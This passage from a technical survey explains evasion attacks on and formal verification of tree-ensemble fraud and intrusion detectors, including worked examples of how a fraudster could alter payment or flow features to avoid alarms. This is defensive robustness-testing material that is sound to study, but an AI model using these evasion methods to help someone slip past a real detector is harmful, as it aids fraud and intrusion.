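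Finding the best change by scoring a separate row for every split in the model is slow. An ensemble of 1,000 trees, each four tests deep, has up to 15,000 splits, and scoring one row takes 4,000 tests, so each step of the attack would need about 60 million tests.

Symbolic prediction avoids most of this work. Instead of sending complete rows down the trees, it sends down the original row with permission to change one feature, and keeps track of the values that feature would need. It follows every branch that needs at most one changed feature and abandons a branch as soon as it would need a second. At each leaf it notes the feature, the range of values that leads there, and the effect on the score. For the 620 payment it would note four changes:

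| Tree | Change needed | Effect on the tree's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amount under 200 | −3 |
| 2 | Fewer than 4 payments | −3 |
| 3 | Account at least 30 days old | −1 |
| 3 | Amount under 300 | +2 |

The algorithm then adds up the effects for each range. An amount under 200 triggers the first and last rows, for a total of −1. Fewer than 4 payments gives −3, the largest drop, so the attack makes that change first and the score falls from 4 to 1. It then repeats the process, lowering the amount below 200 and raising the account's age to 30 days or more, in either order. The score falls to 0 and then to −3.

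The algorithm visits each node at most once, so a step takes O(|f| log |f|) time, where |f| is the size of the model, roughly its number of splits. For 15,000 splits, that is on the order of 200,000 operations, about 300 times fewer than scoring every row separately. Kantchelian and colleagues needed the speed because they generated more than 11 million evading rows for training.

The search shares the main weakness of tree-aware search, which is that it looks only one change ahead. It may therefore change more features than necessary, or stall when no single change helps. It also counts only how many features change, so it treats a change from 5 payments to 3 the same as a change from 5 to 1.

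### Moving from leaf to leaf

Like HopSkipJump, the leaf-tuple attack by Zhang and colleagues starts from a row that already evades the detector, but it moves between regions of constant score instead of following the decision boundary.

Every row reaches one leaf in each tree, and the list of those leaves is its leaf tuple. All rows with the same tuple have the same score, and together they fill a box, with a lower and upper limit for each feature. Within a box, the row closest to the original is easy to find, because each feature can be set independently to the permitted value nearest its original one.

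The payment of 100 from a 60-day-old account lies in the box with amounts under 200, fewer than 4 payments in an hour, and account ages of at least 30 days. In that box, the row closest to the original is a payment of 199, the third in an hour from a 30-day-old account. The attack finds that row directly, whereas HopSkipJump would need many rounds to get close to it.

The attack next examines neighbouring boxes, whose tuples differ from the current box's in only one leaf. It moves to the evading neighbour closest to the original and stops when no neighbour improves on the current box. In the example, every neighbour scores 0 and raises an alarm, so the attack stops at once. The attack has found the best answer, because no other box evades the three-tree detector.

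Zhang and colleagues prove that the attack needs to check only the trees whose splits stop the current row from moving closer. A step therefore takes about as much computation as one query to the whole model, while each step of HopSkipJump takes 100 to 632 queries. When several trees share a split, the attack may change all of them in one step, because a row that crosses the split in one tree crosses it in all of them.

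The attack was compared with others on nine datasets, including one for detecting spam web pages, which had 254 features and was used with a model of 100 boosted trees. The table gives the average L∞ size of the smallest evading change that each method found, with features rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Sign-OPT is another decision-based attack, and Cube is a relative of Square Attack designed for trees. Exact search is guaranteed to find the smallest possible change.

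| Method | Average change | Approximate multiple of the optimum | Seconds per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.023 | 29 | 0.45 |
| Sign-OPT | 0.013 | 16 | 1.01 |
| Cube | 0.003 | 4 | 0.87 |
| Leaf-tuple attack | 0.001 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| Exact search | 0.0008 | 1 | 27.5 |

A tester using only HopSkipJump would have concluded that the detector could withstand changes 29 times larger than it could. Across all nine datasets, the leaf-tuple attack's average change was at most 2.15 times the smallest change that evades detection for ordinary boosted trees, and at most 1.17 times for random forests.

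These distances are measured in feature space, with every feature allowed to change. To use the attack on payments, a tester would have to exclude boxes that require a change to an immutable feature. The attack also needs an evading row to start from, and it can stop at a local optimum if every better box differs in two or more leaves.

### Attacking many inputs

A thorough test attacks thousands of inputs, and most methods start a new search for each one. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, found that evasions of the same model tend to change the same few features. They examined 10,000 evasions on each of two datasets, and fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the evasions.

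The method first attacks a few hundred inputs and counts how often each feature changes. It selects the 5% of features that change most often, tests whether they are enough, and if not, expands the selection to as many as 40% of features. A selection passes if, with 90% confidence, it misses fewer than a quarter of the evasions a full search would find.

For each later input, the method fixes all the other features at their original values and removes the branches that can no longer be reached. For instance, if the account's age is fixed at 10 days, tree 3 shrinks to a single split on the amount at 300. The smaller model gives the same score as the full one for every row the search can still reach, so any of these rows that evades the smaller model also evades the full one.

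On ten datasets, with two existing attacks and three kinds of tree ensemble, searching only the pruned model was nine times faster on average but missed 7.5% of the evasions. A mixed version, which runs the full search whenever the pruned one fails, was four times faster on average and found an evasion whenever the full search could. The gains were inconsistent for datasets with fewer than 25 features.

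If a search of the pruned model finds no evasion, the full model may still have one, because the evasion may need a feature that the method has fixed. In the three-tree detector, fixing the age hides the only evasion. Fixing a feature that the fraudster cannot change hides no evasion the fraudster could use, but fixing one because earlier evasions rarely used it is a shortcut that can.

The mixed version is safe for measuring how many malicious inputs a detector still catches when changes to them are limited to a given size. It is less suitable for measuring the smallest change that evades detection, because Cascioli and colleagues accept the first evasion they find in the pruned model, and the full model may have one that requires a smaller change.

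### Was the attack strong enough?

Let r* be the size of the smallest change that evades the detector. Any evasion a search finds is at least this large, so its size is an upper bound on the detector's robustness. A search that finds nothing gives no information about r*. Likewise, if a detector still flags 95% of malicious inputs under attack, a better attack could lower that figure but not raise it.

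Combining attacks gives a tighter bound on the detection rate if the tester counts an input as evading when any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose two attacks each evade the detector with 3 of 100 flows, and no flow is in both sets. Each attack alone leaves a detection rate of 97%, but an attacker who could choose between them for each flow would reduce it to 94%.

Running an attack for more passes or queries tests whether it has finished. When Zaro ran SimBA for five passes instead of two, the detection rates of both tree ensembles changed by only 0.1 percentage points. This check is necessary but weak. ZOO's results on the phishing data also did not change with more steps, because it failed in the same way each time.

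Restarting the search from different points reduces the risk of settling on a poor local optimum. Zhang and colleagues ran their attack from 20 random starting points and kept the best result. They also tested between 1 and 40 starts, and note that more starts can find smaller changes but need proportionally more computation. Simonetto and colleagues started once from the original row and once from a random row nearby, and found that each start led to evasions that the other missed.

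A random control changes each feature by the full budget in a random direction. An attack that does no better than this control gains nothing from its search. At Zaro's largest budget, random changes left detection at 100.0% for the random forest and 99.9% for XGBoost, and PGD transferred from the substitute gave the same figures. The transfer attack therefore does not show whether the trees are robust. SimBA and tree-aware search did slightly better than the control.

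Another warning sign is an attack that does worse than one it should match or beat. PGD refines FGSM and should be at least as strong, but Rajhans and Khawarey found it weaker against a neural network. They had used ten steps of 0.01, which can move a feature by at most 0.1, although the budget went up to 0.3. With steps of 0.05 or more, PGD was stronger than FGSM.

The best check is to compare the attack with exact search on a sample small enough for exact search to finish. At the largest budget, the random forest's detection rate was 99.3% under Zaro's tree-aware search, and exact search put the true rate between 98.8% and 99.3%. For XGBoost, the rate was 99.2% under the tree-aware search, and exact search put it between 99.3% and 99.7%. The tree-aware result for XGBoost is slightly below the exact range, which should be impossible because no search can find more evasions than exist. The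 two runs must have differed in their flows, their rules for valid rows or how they averaged the results. A tester who sees such a mismatch should rerun both on identical inputs before relying on either.

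## When can resistance to evasion be proved?

An attack that finds no evasion doesn't prove that none exists. Exact methods can prove this for a given input by ruling out every permitted change at once. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that such checks take a lot of computation but are generally possible for decision trees, unlike for state-of-the-art neural networks. For an ensemble, the time they take depends heavily on the number of trees and on how often different trees test the same features.

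### Two questions to ask

A tester can look for r*, the size of the smallest change that evades the detector, or can set limits on what the attacker may change and check whether any input within those limits scores below the alarm threshold. The second test is usually more useful to a defender. If no such input exists, the tester can certify the original input, because the detector will flag it however the attacker alters it within the limits. The **certified detection rate** is the share of malicious test inputs that the tester can certify. Inputs that the detector misses even without an attack count as failures.

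Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, estimate r* by asking ten times whether an evasion exists within a given budget, halving the range of possible budgets each time. (The lead author is Hongge Chen, not the Yizheng Chen behind the cost ratings for Twitter spam.) A proof that no evasion exists within 0.03 gives a lower bound, since r* must then be larger than 0.03, whereas an attack can give only an upper bound.

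### Why exact answers are possible but hard

The trees' splits divide the endless rows an attacker could choose from into a finite number of boxes, and all rows in a box get the same score. The three-tree detector has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 boxes, so scoring one row from each covers every possible payment. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) contrasts this finite set of boxes with neural networks, whose decision boundaries are continuous.

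Real ensembles have too many boxes to list. The XGBoost model in the bank profile by Mestre and colleagues has 250 trees with up to 64 leaves each, which allows up to 64^250 combinations of leaves, a number with 452 digits. Most of these combinations are impossible because their leaves have conflicting conditions. For example, one leaf may require an amount under 200 and another an amount of 300 or more. The hard part is finding the possible combinations without trying them all.

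Kantchelian and colleagues proved that this task is NP-complete, which means that no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. It gives a list of clauses, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The proof converts any such list into a tree ensemble:

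1. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true".
2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables in turn.
3. Only one path through that tree makes the clause false. In the example, it is the path where A is false, B is true and C is false. The leaf at its end outputs −m, where m is the number of clauses, and all other leaves output 1.

With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies them all scores 13. An input that breaks one scores 12 − 13 = −1, and breaking more lowers the score further, so finding an input with a positive score is the same as solving the 3-SAT problem. An evader wants a low score, but the proof also works with the signs of all the leaves reversed. It doesn't depend on any distance limit, so finding an evading row can be hard even when the row may lie anywhere in the feature space.

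This describes the worst case. Trees trained on payments or network traffic don't normally encode logic puzzles, and exact search often finishes quickly on them.

For a single tree, r* is always easy to find, because the tree's leaves don't have to be compatible with those of another tree. Chen and colleagues compute each leaf's box in one pass through the tree and measure its distance from the original input, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes. The distance to the nearest leaf on the wrong side of the threshold is r*. If tree 3 were the whole detector, only its leaf for accounts at least 30 days old would score below 0. A payment from a 10-day-old account is 20 days away from that leaf, so r* would be 20 days, or 0.02 on the rescaled features.

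### Writing the trees as a mixed-integer program

For ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues find the nearest evasion with a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A general-purpose solver first lets those variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a bound on the answer. It then fixes them one at a time and abandons any combination of values that cannot lead to a better solution than the best found so far.

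The program has a variable for each split. For the three-tree detector, these predicate variables are

- p1 = 1 if the amount is under 200, and 0 otherwise
- p2 = 1 if the amount is under 300
- p3 = 1 if there are fewer than 4 payments in the hour
- p4 = 1 if the account is under 30 days old

An amount under 200 is also under 300, so the program requires p1 ≤ p2. For a feature with many splits, it sorts the splits from lowest threshold to highest and requires each split's variable to be no larger than the next one's.

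Each leaf also has a variable, which equals 1 if the input reaches that leaf. In tree 3, let c1 stand for the leaf for older accounts, c2 for younger accounts with amounts under 300, and c3 for younger accounts with larger amounts. The constraints are

c1 + c2 + c3 = 1

c2 + c3 = p4

c2 ≤ p2 ≤ 1 − c3

The first allows exactly one leaf. The second sends young accounts to c2 or c3, and the third uses the amount to choose between them. Trees 1 and 2 each have one split, so their outputs are 2 − 3p1 and 2 − 3p3.

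The mislabel constraint then requires the outputs to add up to a score that raises no alarm:

(2 − 3p1) + (2 − 3p3) + (2c2 − c1) ≤ −1

Scores in this example are whole numbers, so "at most −1" means the same as "below 0".

The last ingredient is the objective. For the payment of 620, the fifth in an hour from a 10-day-old account, the number of changed features is

p2 + p3 + (1 − p4)

The smallest value that satisfies all the constraints is 3, so the fraudster has to change all three features. To minimise the total size of the changes instead, the program weights each split by the additional change needed to cross it. Lowering the amount to 299 changes it by 321, and lowering it further to 199 adds another 100, so the amount contributes 321p2 + 100p1 to the total. For the L∞ norm, the program adds one variable that must be at least as large as every feature's change, and minimises that variable.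 On the rescaled features, the minimum is 0.421, which is the change in the amount.

### Adding what the attacker cannot do

A feature that the attacker cannot change becomes an equation. If the account's age is fixed at 10 days, then p4 = 1, tree 3 outputs 2p2, and the score becomes

4 − 3p1 − 3p3 + 2p2

Because p2 is at least p1, the score is at least 4 − p1 − 3p3, which is at least 4 − 1 − 3 = 0. The mislabel constraint requires a score of −1 or less, so the program has no solution. When a solver reports that such a program is infeasible, it has proved that the detector always flags the input.

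Rules about valid rows work similarly. Suppose a flow's protocol takes up K columns, exactly one of which must contain a 1. If p_i = 1 means that column i contains a 0, the rule is

p_1 + … + p_K = K − 1

When Zaro applied the program to network flows, the constraints also required counts to be whole numbers and the mean of each quantity to lie between its minimum and maximum.

A linear program cannot directly multiply two variables, so it cannot express some rules, such as the rule that a flow's total bytes must equal its packet count times its average packet size. Leaving out such a rule does not invalidate a proof of resistance, because it only gives the attacker more rows to choose from. But if the solver finds an evasion, the tester has to check whether a real flow could produce it.

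Rounding can also cause errors. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) checks XGBoost models of ground movement in earthquakes, using a solver for logical formulas instead of a mixed-integer program. XGBoost stores numbers with 32-bit precision, while the solver calculates exactly, so a value very close to a split could go left in one and right in the other. To prevent this, the study first converts all splits and inputs to 32-bit numbers. A tester can catch a false evasion by running it through the real model, but can't catch a false proof this way because it comes with no example to run.

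### The digit experiment of 2016

Kantchelian and colleagues used exact search to compare tree ensembles with other models on handwritten digits. Each model distinguished 2s from 6s in 784-pixel images. The boosted model had 1,000 trees up to 4 tests deep, and the random forest had 80 trees up to 22 deep. The error rate was 0.25% for the boosted model, 0.20% for the random forest, and 0.25% for a neural network.

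The two tree ensembles were nevertheless the least robust models in the comparison under all four norms, when tested on 100 digits that every model classified correctly. Under L1 and L2, negligible changes fooled them.

The comparison may overstate the robustness of the neural network and of the support vector machine that came out as the most robust. Exact search was not available for either, so their results come from attacks that may have missed smaller changes. The linear models had exact results. For a fraud or intrusion detector, the experiment is mainly of historical interest. It showed that accurate trees can be very easy to evade when an attacker can change every feature independently, as with pixels.

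### Checking which leaves fit together

Chen and colleagues avoid a full search by computing a bound that is often good enough. They represent the ensemble as a graph. Each point is a leaf the attacker can reach, and a line connects two leaves from different trees if some input could reach both.

Any input reaches one leaf in each tree, and those leaves form a clique, meaning that each is connected to all the others. Conversely, if a group has one leaf from each tree and every pair overlaps, some input reaches them all. This is true because the leaves are boxes, whereas three circles can overlap in pairs without having any point in common. With boxes, each feature can be considered separately. If every pair of ranges for a feature overlaps, the highest lower limit is below the lowest upper limit, and the values in between belong to all the ranges. The yes-or-no question therefore becomes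 whether the graph contains a clique with one leaf per tree whose outputs add up to less than the threshold.

The quickest way to compute a bound is to ignore the connections and add up the lowest output each tree can reach. With the account's age fixed at 10 days, trees 1 and 2 can each reach −1 and tree 3 can reach 0, so the bound is −2. That is below the threshold of 0, but it doesn't show whether the detector can be evaded, because there may be no payment that scores −2.

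The next level merges trees and keeps only the compatible pairs of leaves. Merging trees 1 and 3 gives:

| Tree 1 | Tree 3 | Amounts that reach both | Combined output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 (−1) | Under 300 (+2) | Under 200 | 1 |
| Under 200 (−1) | 300 or more (0) | None | Impossible |
| 200 or more (+2) | Under 300 (+2) | 200 to under 300 | 4 |
| 200 or more (+2) | 300 or more (0) | 300 or more | 2 |

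Tree 1 reaches its minimum only for small amounts and tree 3 only for large ones, so together they output at least 1. Adding tree 2's minimum of −1 gives a true minimum of 0, so the detector always flags the payment.

The choice of trees to merge affects the bound. Merging trees 1 and 2 first would leave it at −2, because they test different features and all their leaves are compatible. The method would then have to merge all three trees at the next level. Every level gives a valid bound, so the tester can stop at any time, but reaching the final level of a large ensemble can take exponential time.

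Chen and colleagues compared this multi-level method with the mixed-integer program on boosted models. The times below are averages per input, and the last column shows how much of the exact distance r* the faster method could prove safe.

| Data | Trees | Maximum depth | Features | Mixed-integer program | Multi-level bound | Share of r* proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 8 | 0.06 s | 0.02 s | 86% |
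| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 784 | 23 s | 0.6 s | 81% |
| Spam web pages | 100 | 8 | 254 | 47 s | 0.4 s | 66% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 300 | 8 | 28 | 68 min | 1.3 s | 79% |

Letting the program's integer variables take fractional values also gives a valid bound, but a poor one. On the particle-physics data, the bound was only an eighth of r* and still took 50 minutes per input to compute.

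The multi-level method lets a tester set a separate range of permitted values for each feature. The tester can freeze some features and set different limits for increases and decreases in others. Letting only one feature vary at a time shows which features could change the decision on their own. However, the method cannot enforce rules that link features, such as allowing only one protocol at a time.

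### Veritas

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas, a search that can apply such rules. Veritas chooses leaves one tree at a time. For each partial choice, it adds the outputs chosen so far to the lowest compatible output in each remaining tree. This estimate never exceeds the lowest score the partial choice can lead to. Veritas always extends the partial choice with the lowest estimate, and it drops a partial choice as soon as it breaks a rule.

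With the account's age fixed, Veritas needs only one step on the three-tree detector. If it chooses the leaf in tree 1 for amounts under 200, the only compatible leaf in tree 3 outputs 2, so the estimate is −1 − 1 + 2 = 0. If it chooses tree 1's other leaf, the estimate is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. Neither choice can lead to a score below 0, which completes the proof.

On larger models, Veritas can give less weight to the trees it hasn't reached yet. This helps it complete a full set of leaves sooner, and any input that reaches those leaves gives a score the attacker can achieve. At any moment, the tester then has a lower bound on the attacker's lowest possible score, from the best estimate, and an upper bound, from the best example found. If the estimate is at or above the threshold, the tester can certify the input. If the example scores below the threshold, it is an evasion. Otherwise, the search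 has to continue.

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the multi-level method on 2,160 random problems for each of four datasets. The models had 25 to 500 trees, each three to eight tests deep. Each method had 30 seconds per problem, and Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often.

Cascioli and colleagues measured how long Veritas and the mixed-integer program took to process 10,000 inputs, with a limit of one minute per input and six hours overall:

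| Data | Boosted trees, program | Boosted trees, Veritas | Random forest, program | Random forest, Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover | 7.7 min | 6 s | 5.6 h | 1.1 min |
| Spam web pages | 24 min | 26 s | Unfinished after 6 h | 12.5 min |
| Particle physics | 3.7 h | 1.4 min | Unfinished after 6 h | 60 min |

The comparison somewhat favours Veritas, because Veritas searched only for an evasion within a fixed distance, while the program searched for the nearest one, which can be much harder. Random forests took far longer than boosted trees with both methods, probably because their trees tend to be deeper.

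Published running times are a poor guide to how long the program will take on another model. On particle-physics data, it averaged 1.3 seconds per input for Cascioli and colleagues' boosted trees, but 68 minutes for Chen and colleagues' 300-tree model. A tester should time the program on a small sample of inputs before planning a full run.

### Ensembles built to be easy to check

A defender can also train an ensemble that is easy to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduced large-spread ensembles, and *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extended them to boosted trees. In a large-spread ensemble, any two splits on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, where k is the most the attacker can change any feature. The attacker can therefore push a given feature across a split in only one tree, so changes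 aimed at different trees never conflict. Adding up each tree's lowest reachable output then gives the ensemble's exact minimum output under attack, in time proportional to the number of nodes.

Trees 1 and 3 in the three-tree detector split on the amount at values 100 apart, so the detector meets the condition only if k is below 50. The fraudster in the earlier example could change the amount freely, which is why adding up the minimums gave −2 instead of 0.

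This shortcut works for L∞ limits. If the limit applies instead to the total change or to the number of changed features, the attacker has to choose which trees to target. Calzavara and colleagues prove that the problem is still NP-hard in this case, but they give an algorithm that is fast when the limit is small.

Such models can be trained with a version of LightGBM changed to skip any split too close to one in an earlier tree. On the spam web pages, with an L∞ budget of 0.0008, the resulting model matched the 99% accuracy of an ordinary one. Checking its resistance to evasion on 500 pages took 4 seconds, compared with 2,142 seconds for an existing exact verifier on an ordinary model of the same size. Designing the model for attackers who may change up to three features by any amount reduced accuracy to 96%.

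These results are less useful for detectors because none of the L∞ budgets in the experiments exceeded 0.03. If features run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by 0.2, splits on the same feature in different trees must be more than 0.4 apart, so at most three trees could use each feature. Features the attacker can't change would need no such spacing, so the approach might still suit a detector that relies mainly on those.

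### When time runs out

Some inputs would take hours, so testers usually set a time limit. For each input, the solver then finds an evasion, proves that none exists, or gives up. Let C be the number of certified inputs, U the number left undecided and N the total. The share of inputs that the detector would really flag under the best possible attack lies in the range

C/N ≤ true rate ≤ (C + U)/N

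Suppose a test has 1,000 malicious inputs. The detector misses 10 without any attack, and the solver finds evasions for 20, certifies 930 and leaves 40 undecided. The share of inputs that the detector would catch despite an attack is therefore between 93% and 97%. Only the lower figure is proved, so that is the figure to compare with a requirement.

The range can be too wide to be useful. With a limit of 10 seconds per page, Calzavara and colleagues could show only that an ordinary LightGBM model was robust on between 61% and 98% of the spam pages. When they let the attacker change a few features by any amount, the solver reached no answer on more than 90% of pages.

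Testers can't safely assume that the undecided inputs would turn out like the rest, because the hardest cases are probably those whose lowest reachable score is close to the threshold. More time can narrow the range from both ends, and a fast attack on the undecided inputs can lower the upper end. A few inputs may also stay undecided because the solver's supposed evasion does not evade the real model, as happened with some of the 49 undecided flows in Zaro's tests.

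Recording the lowest reachable score, or a lower bound on it, is more useful than recording only "certified". The three-tree payment cannot score below 0, so its certificate holds for any threshold up to 0 but not for a threshold of 1.

### What a proof does not cover

A proof of resistance covers only the changes that its constraints allow. The proof for the 620 payment depends on the equation p4 = 1, which fixes the account's age. If the fraudster can buy an older account, the proof is still mathematically correct, but it doesn't rule out evasion with that account. Side effects can cause the same problem. A test may freeze the features that describe a server's replies, but if slowing the attack also changes those replies, the real flow falls outside the region the solver checked.

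Rows that no real event could produce cause the opposite error, making the certified detection rate lower than it should be. An input may fail certification only because of an evading row in which, for example, the total bytes don't match the packet sizes.

The proof also applies only to one particular model and doesn't carry over when that model is retrained. The certificates in *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) cover a linear model derived from a forest, not the forest itself, and they measure changes along the trees' paths instead of in the raw features.

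A certified detection rate covers only the inputs in the test, whereas the earthquake study proves properties for every input within stated bounds. The recent paper *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* measures how much an ensemble violates a property, not just whether it does, and *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) does something similar for sensitivity. Checking a property of the whole model can expose problems that a proof about one payment misses. For example, with a threshold of 0, the three-tree detector flags every payment from an account under 30 days old, fraudulent or not. The fraudster with the 10-day-old account cannot evade it for that reason, but no bank could accept so many false alarms.

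Finally, these proofs cover only changes to known attacks. A detector can still miss most attacks of a type absent from its training data, as Zaro's test with port scans showed.

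## How well do tree-based intrusion detectors hold up?

Published results vary widely. In tests from November 2026, Zaro let an attacker alter malicious flows within realistic limits, and a random forest and an XGBoost model still flagged more than 99% of them. Other studies from 2024 and 2026 report tree ensembles that miss nearly every altered attack. The studies differ most in what they let the attacker change, and some use faulty data.

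### Faults in the benchmark data

Zaro used CIC-IDS2017, which the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded over five days on a test network. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen retraced how the institute turned the packets into labelled flows. They found errors at almost every stage.

In the most common error, CICFlowMeter ended a TCP flow at the first packet with a FIN flag. A TCP connection closes only after both sides have sent such a packet, so the rest of the connection became a separate flow, usually two packets long, with the same label as the original. These leftovers made up 25.9% of the dataset and up to half of some attack types.

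Many labels were also wrong. The institute labelled flows by address and time, so any flow from an attacking machine to its victim during an attack counted as malicious, even if the attacker sent no data. Many of the "web attacks" and much of the "botnet traffic" were empty connections. One attack tool was supposed to exhaust a web server by keeping connections open, but it asked the server to close them.

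Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022), Liu, Engelen and colleagues extended the work to CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a similar dataset recorded a year later, and released improved versions of both. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets, duplicated features and inconsistent timestamps as further faults.

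These errors can distort an evasion test in either direction. If an empty connection is labelled as an attack, the test counts a miss when the detector lets it pass, even though the connection does no harm. Duplicates can make a detector look better than it is, because it can memorise a flow that appears in both the training and test data. Zaro found that even in the improved version, 18% of the 2.1 million usable flows were exact duplicates, and removed them before splitting the data.

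Near-copies are harder to remove. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023) points out that CIC-IDS2017 cuts single communications into several similar flows, so a random split spreads them across the training and test data. To measure the effect, Zaro repeated the experiment with the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic for training and the latest 30% for testing. Detection of unaltered attacks fell from 100.0% to 99.5% for the random forest and 99.8% for XGBoost. The overlap therefore explains little of the trees' accuracy, although a split that kept whole sessions together would be a stricter check.

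The attacks in a test network come from particular machines at particular times, so a model can recognise them from an address or a timestamp without learning how they behave, which is called shortcut learning. Engelen and colleagues recommend removing flow IDs, addresses, source ports and timestamps before training, and Zaro did so.

### Altering known attacks

Zaro grouped the attacks into six families: denial of service (DoS), distributed denial of service (DDoS), port scans, password guessing, botnet traffic and attacks on web applications. For each of five random seeds, Zaro drew new samples and retrained a random forest, an XGBoost model and two neural networks (a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer). Zaro set each model's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate.

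The simulated attacker controlled what its own machine sent and when, but not how the server replied. It could therefore change 42 of the 82 features, including the size, number and timing of its packets, the duration of the flow and the overall data rates. The server's replies, the TCP flags, the protocol and the initial window sizes stayed fixed.

Zaro measured the changes on a logarithmic scale and divided them by σ, each feature's standard deviation on that scale. With a budget of ε, the attacker can multiply or divide 1 + |x| by up to

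exp(εσ)

At a budget of 0.2, this factor is 1.9 for the median changeable feature, so a value of 1,000 could fall to about 526 or rise to about 1,901. For the middle half of the features, the factor is between 1.4 and 2.8. An attacker could plausibly make changes of this size by padding packets or sending them more slowly.

The table shows the lowest detection rate that any of Zaro's attacks achieved against each model.

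| Model | No attack | Budget up to 0.2 | Budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 66.7% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 90.9% | 18.7% |

Exact search confirmed the result for the tree ensembles. At a budget of 0.2, it certified at least 99.8% of the sampled malicious flows for the random forest and 100.0% for XGBoost, after rounding. The attack and exact search results differ by a few tenths of a percentage point, as they did at the larger budget.

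Zaro had not expected the trees to do so well. One possible reason, which Zaro did not test, is that many of their splits use features the attacker can't change, like the account's age in the three-tree detector.

The result also depends on the false-positive rate. Ten analysts on the example network could handle a rate of at most about 0.04%. Reaching that rate would require a higher threshold, which would make evasion easier, but Zaro did not report how the trees would perform at that rate.

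### Flows that no packets could produce

CICFlowMeter calculates some features from others. Suppose a flow carries 10,000 bytes in 10 seconds, or 1,000 bytes a second. If an attack doubles the duration to 20 seconds but leaves the rate at 1,000, the row describes a flow that can't exist.

Zaro audited the altered flows for eight such relationships, all of which held in every unaltered test flow. Averaged over the eight relationships, 74% to 93% of altered flows broke a relationship that involved a changed feature, depending on the attack and the budget. Even at the smallest budget, 0.05, 74% to 81% did. Most of the altered flows in the main experiment were therefore impossible.

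Zaro then reran most of the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. In the example, this repair would set the rate to 500. The repair can weaken an attack by ruling out impossible rows, but it can also help the attacker by moving a feature across a split. It made almost no difference to the tree models. Under SimBA at a budget of 0.5, the random forest's detection rate was 99.7% with the repair and 99.8% without it, while XGBoost's was 99.4% with the repair and 99.3% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

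Zaro did not rerun the exact search with these rules, but its certificates remain valid because extra rules only narrow the attacker's choices. The repair can't show whether real packets could produce the remaining rows, because Zaro altered feature rows and generated no traffic.

### Attacks missing from the training data

Zaro originally planned to use altered attacks as stand-ins for unknown ones, and added a test on held-out attack families only to check that they were good substitutes. The altered attacks turned out to be poor substitutes, and the study became about that mismatch.

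A held-out family test removes one type of attack from the training data, retrains the detector, resets its threshold and measures how much of the missing type it detects. Zaro ran the test on both improved datasets, with five seeds for 2017 and three for 2018:

| Family left out | Random forest, 2017 | XGBoost, 2017 | Random forest, 2018 | XGBoost, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
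| DDoS | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.3% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 44.5% | 17.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 55.7% | 14.5% |
| **Mean** | **76.2%** | **40.2%** | **83.3%** | **71.0%** |

On the 2017 data, the two tree ensembles resisted altered attacks equally well, but XGBoost detected only about half as much of the unseen families as the random forest did. Testing robustness alone would not have revealed this difference. The neural networks detected even less of the unseen families, averaging 25.8% for the 1D-CNN and 22.8% for the FT-Transformer.

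The trees probably detected DDoS because DoS attacks, which produce similar floods of traffic, were still in the training data. The training data contained nothing as similar to port scans or web attacks. Weighting each family by its number of test flows raises the 2017 means to 85.1% and 70.0%, because DoS and DDoS supply most of the flows.

The results also vary with the random seed. The random forest detected 81% to 85% of the held-out port scans in two of the five seeds, but only 23% to 26% in the other three. The 2017 figures for web attacks are especially uncertain because each seed had only 32 test flows.

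On the 2018 data, the tree ensembles again detected nearly all altered attacks (99.8% for the random forest and 99.1% for XGBoost). They also detected most of the unseen families, but still missed many port scans and web attacks. How well a detector catches new attacks therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

Zaro tested two alternatives on the 2017 data. The first trained models only on harmless traffic and flagged whatever looked unusual. An isolation forest, which scores flows by how easily random splits separate them from the rest, detected 10.5% of the unseen families, and a neural network called an autoencoder detected 4.6%. A lot of harmless traffic is also unusual, so few attacks looked more unusual than the most unusual 1% of it. The second trained the trees to classify flows by attack family and flagged any flow that they could not confidently classify as harmless. XGBoost's average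 rose to 52.7%, but the random forest's fell to 67.0%.

### Why AUROC hides the misses

In the 2017 held-out tests, XGBoost had a slightly higher mean AUROC than the random forest (0.966 versus 0.963), but it detected far fewer attacks at the threshold used.

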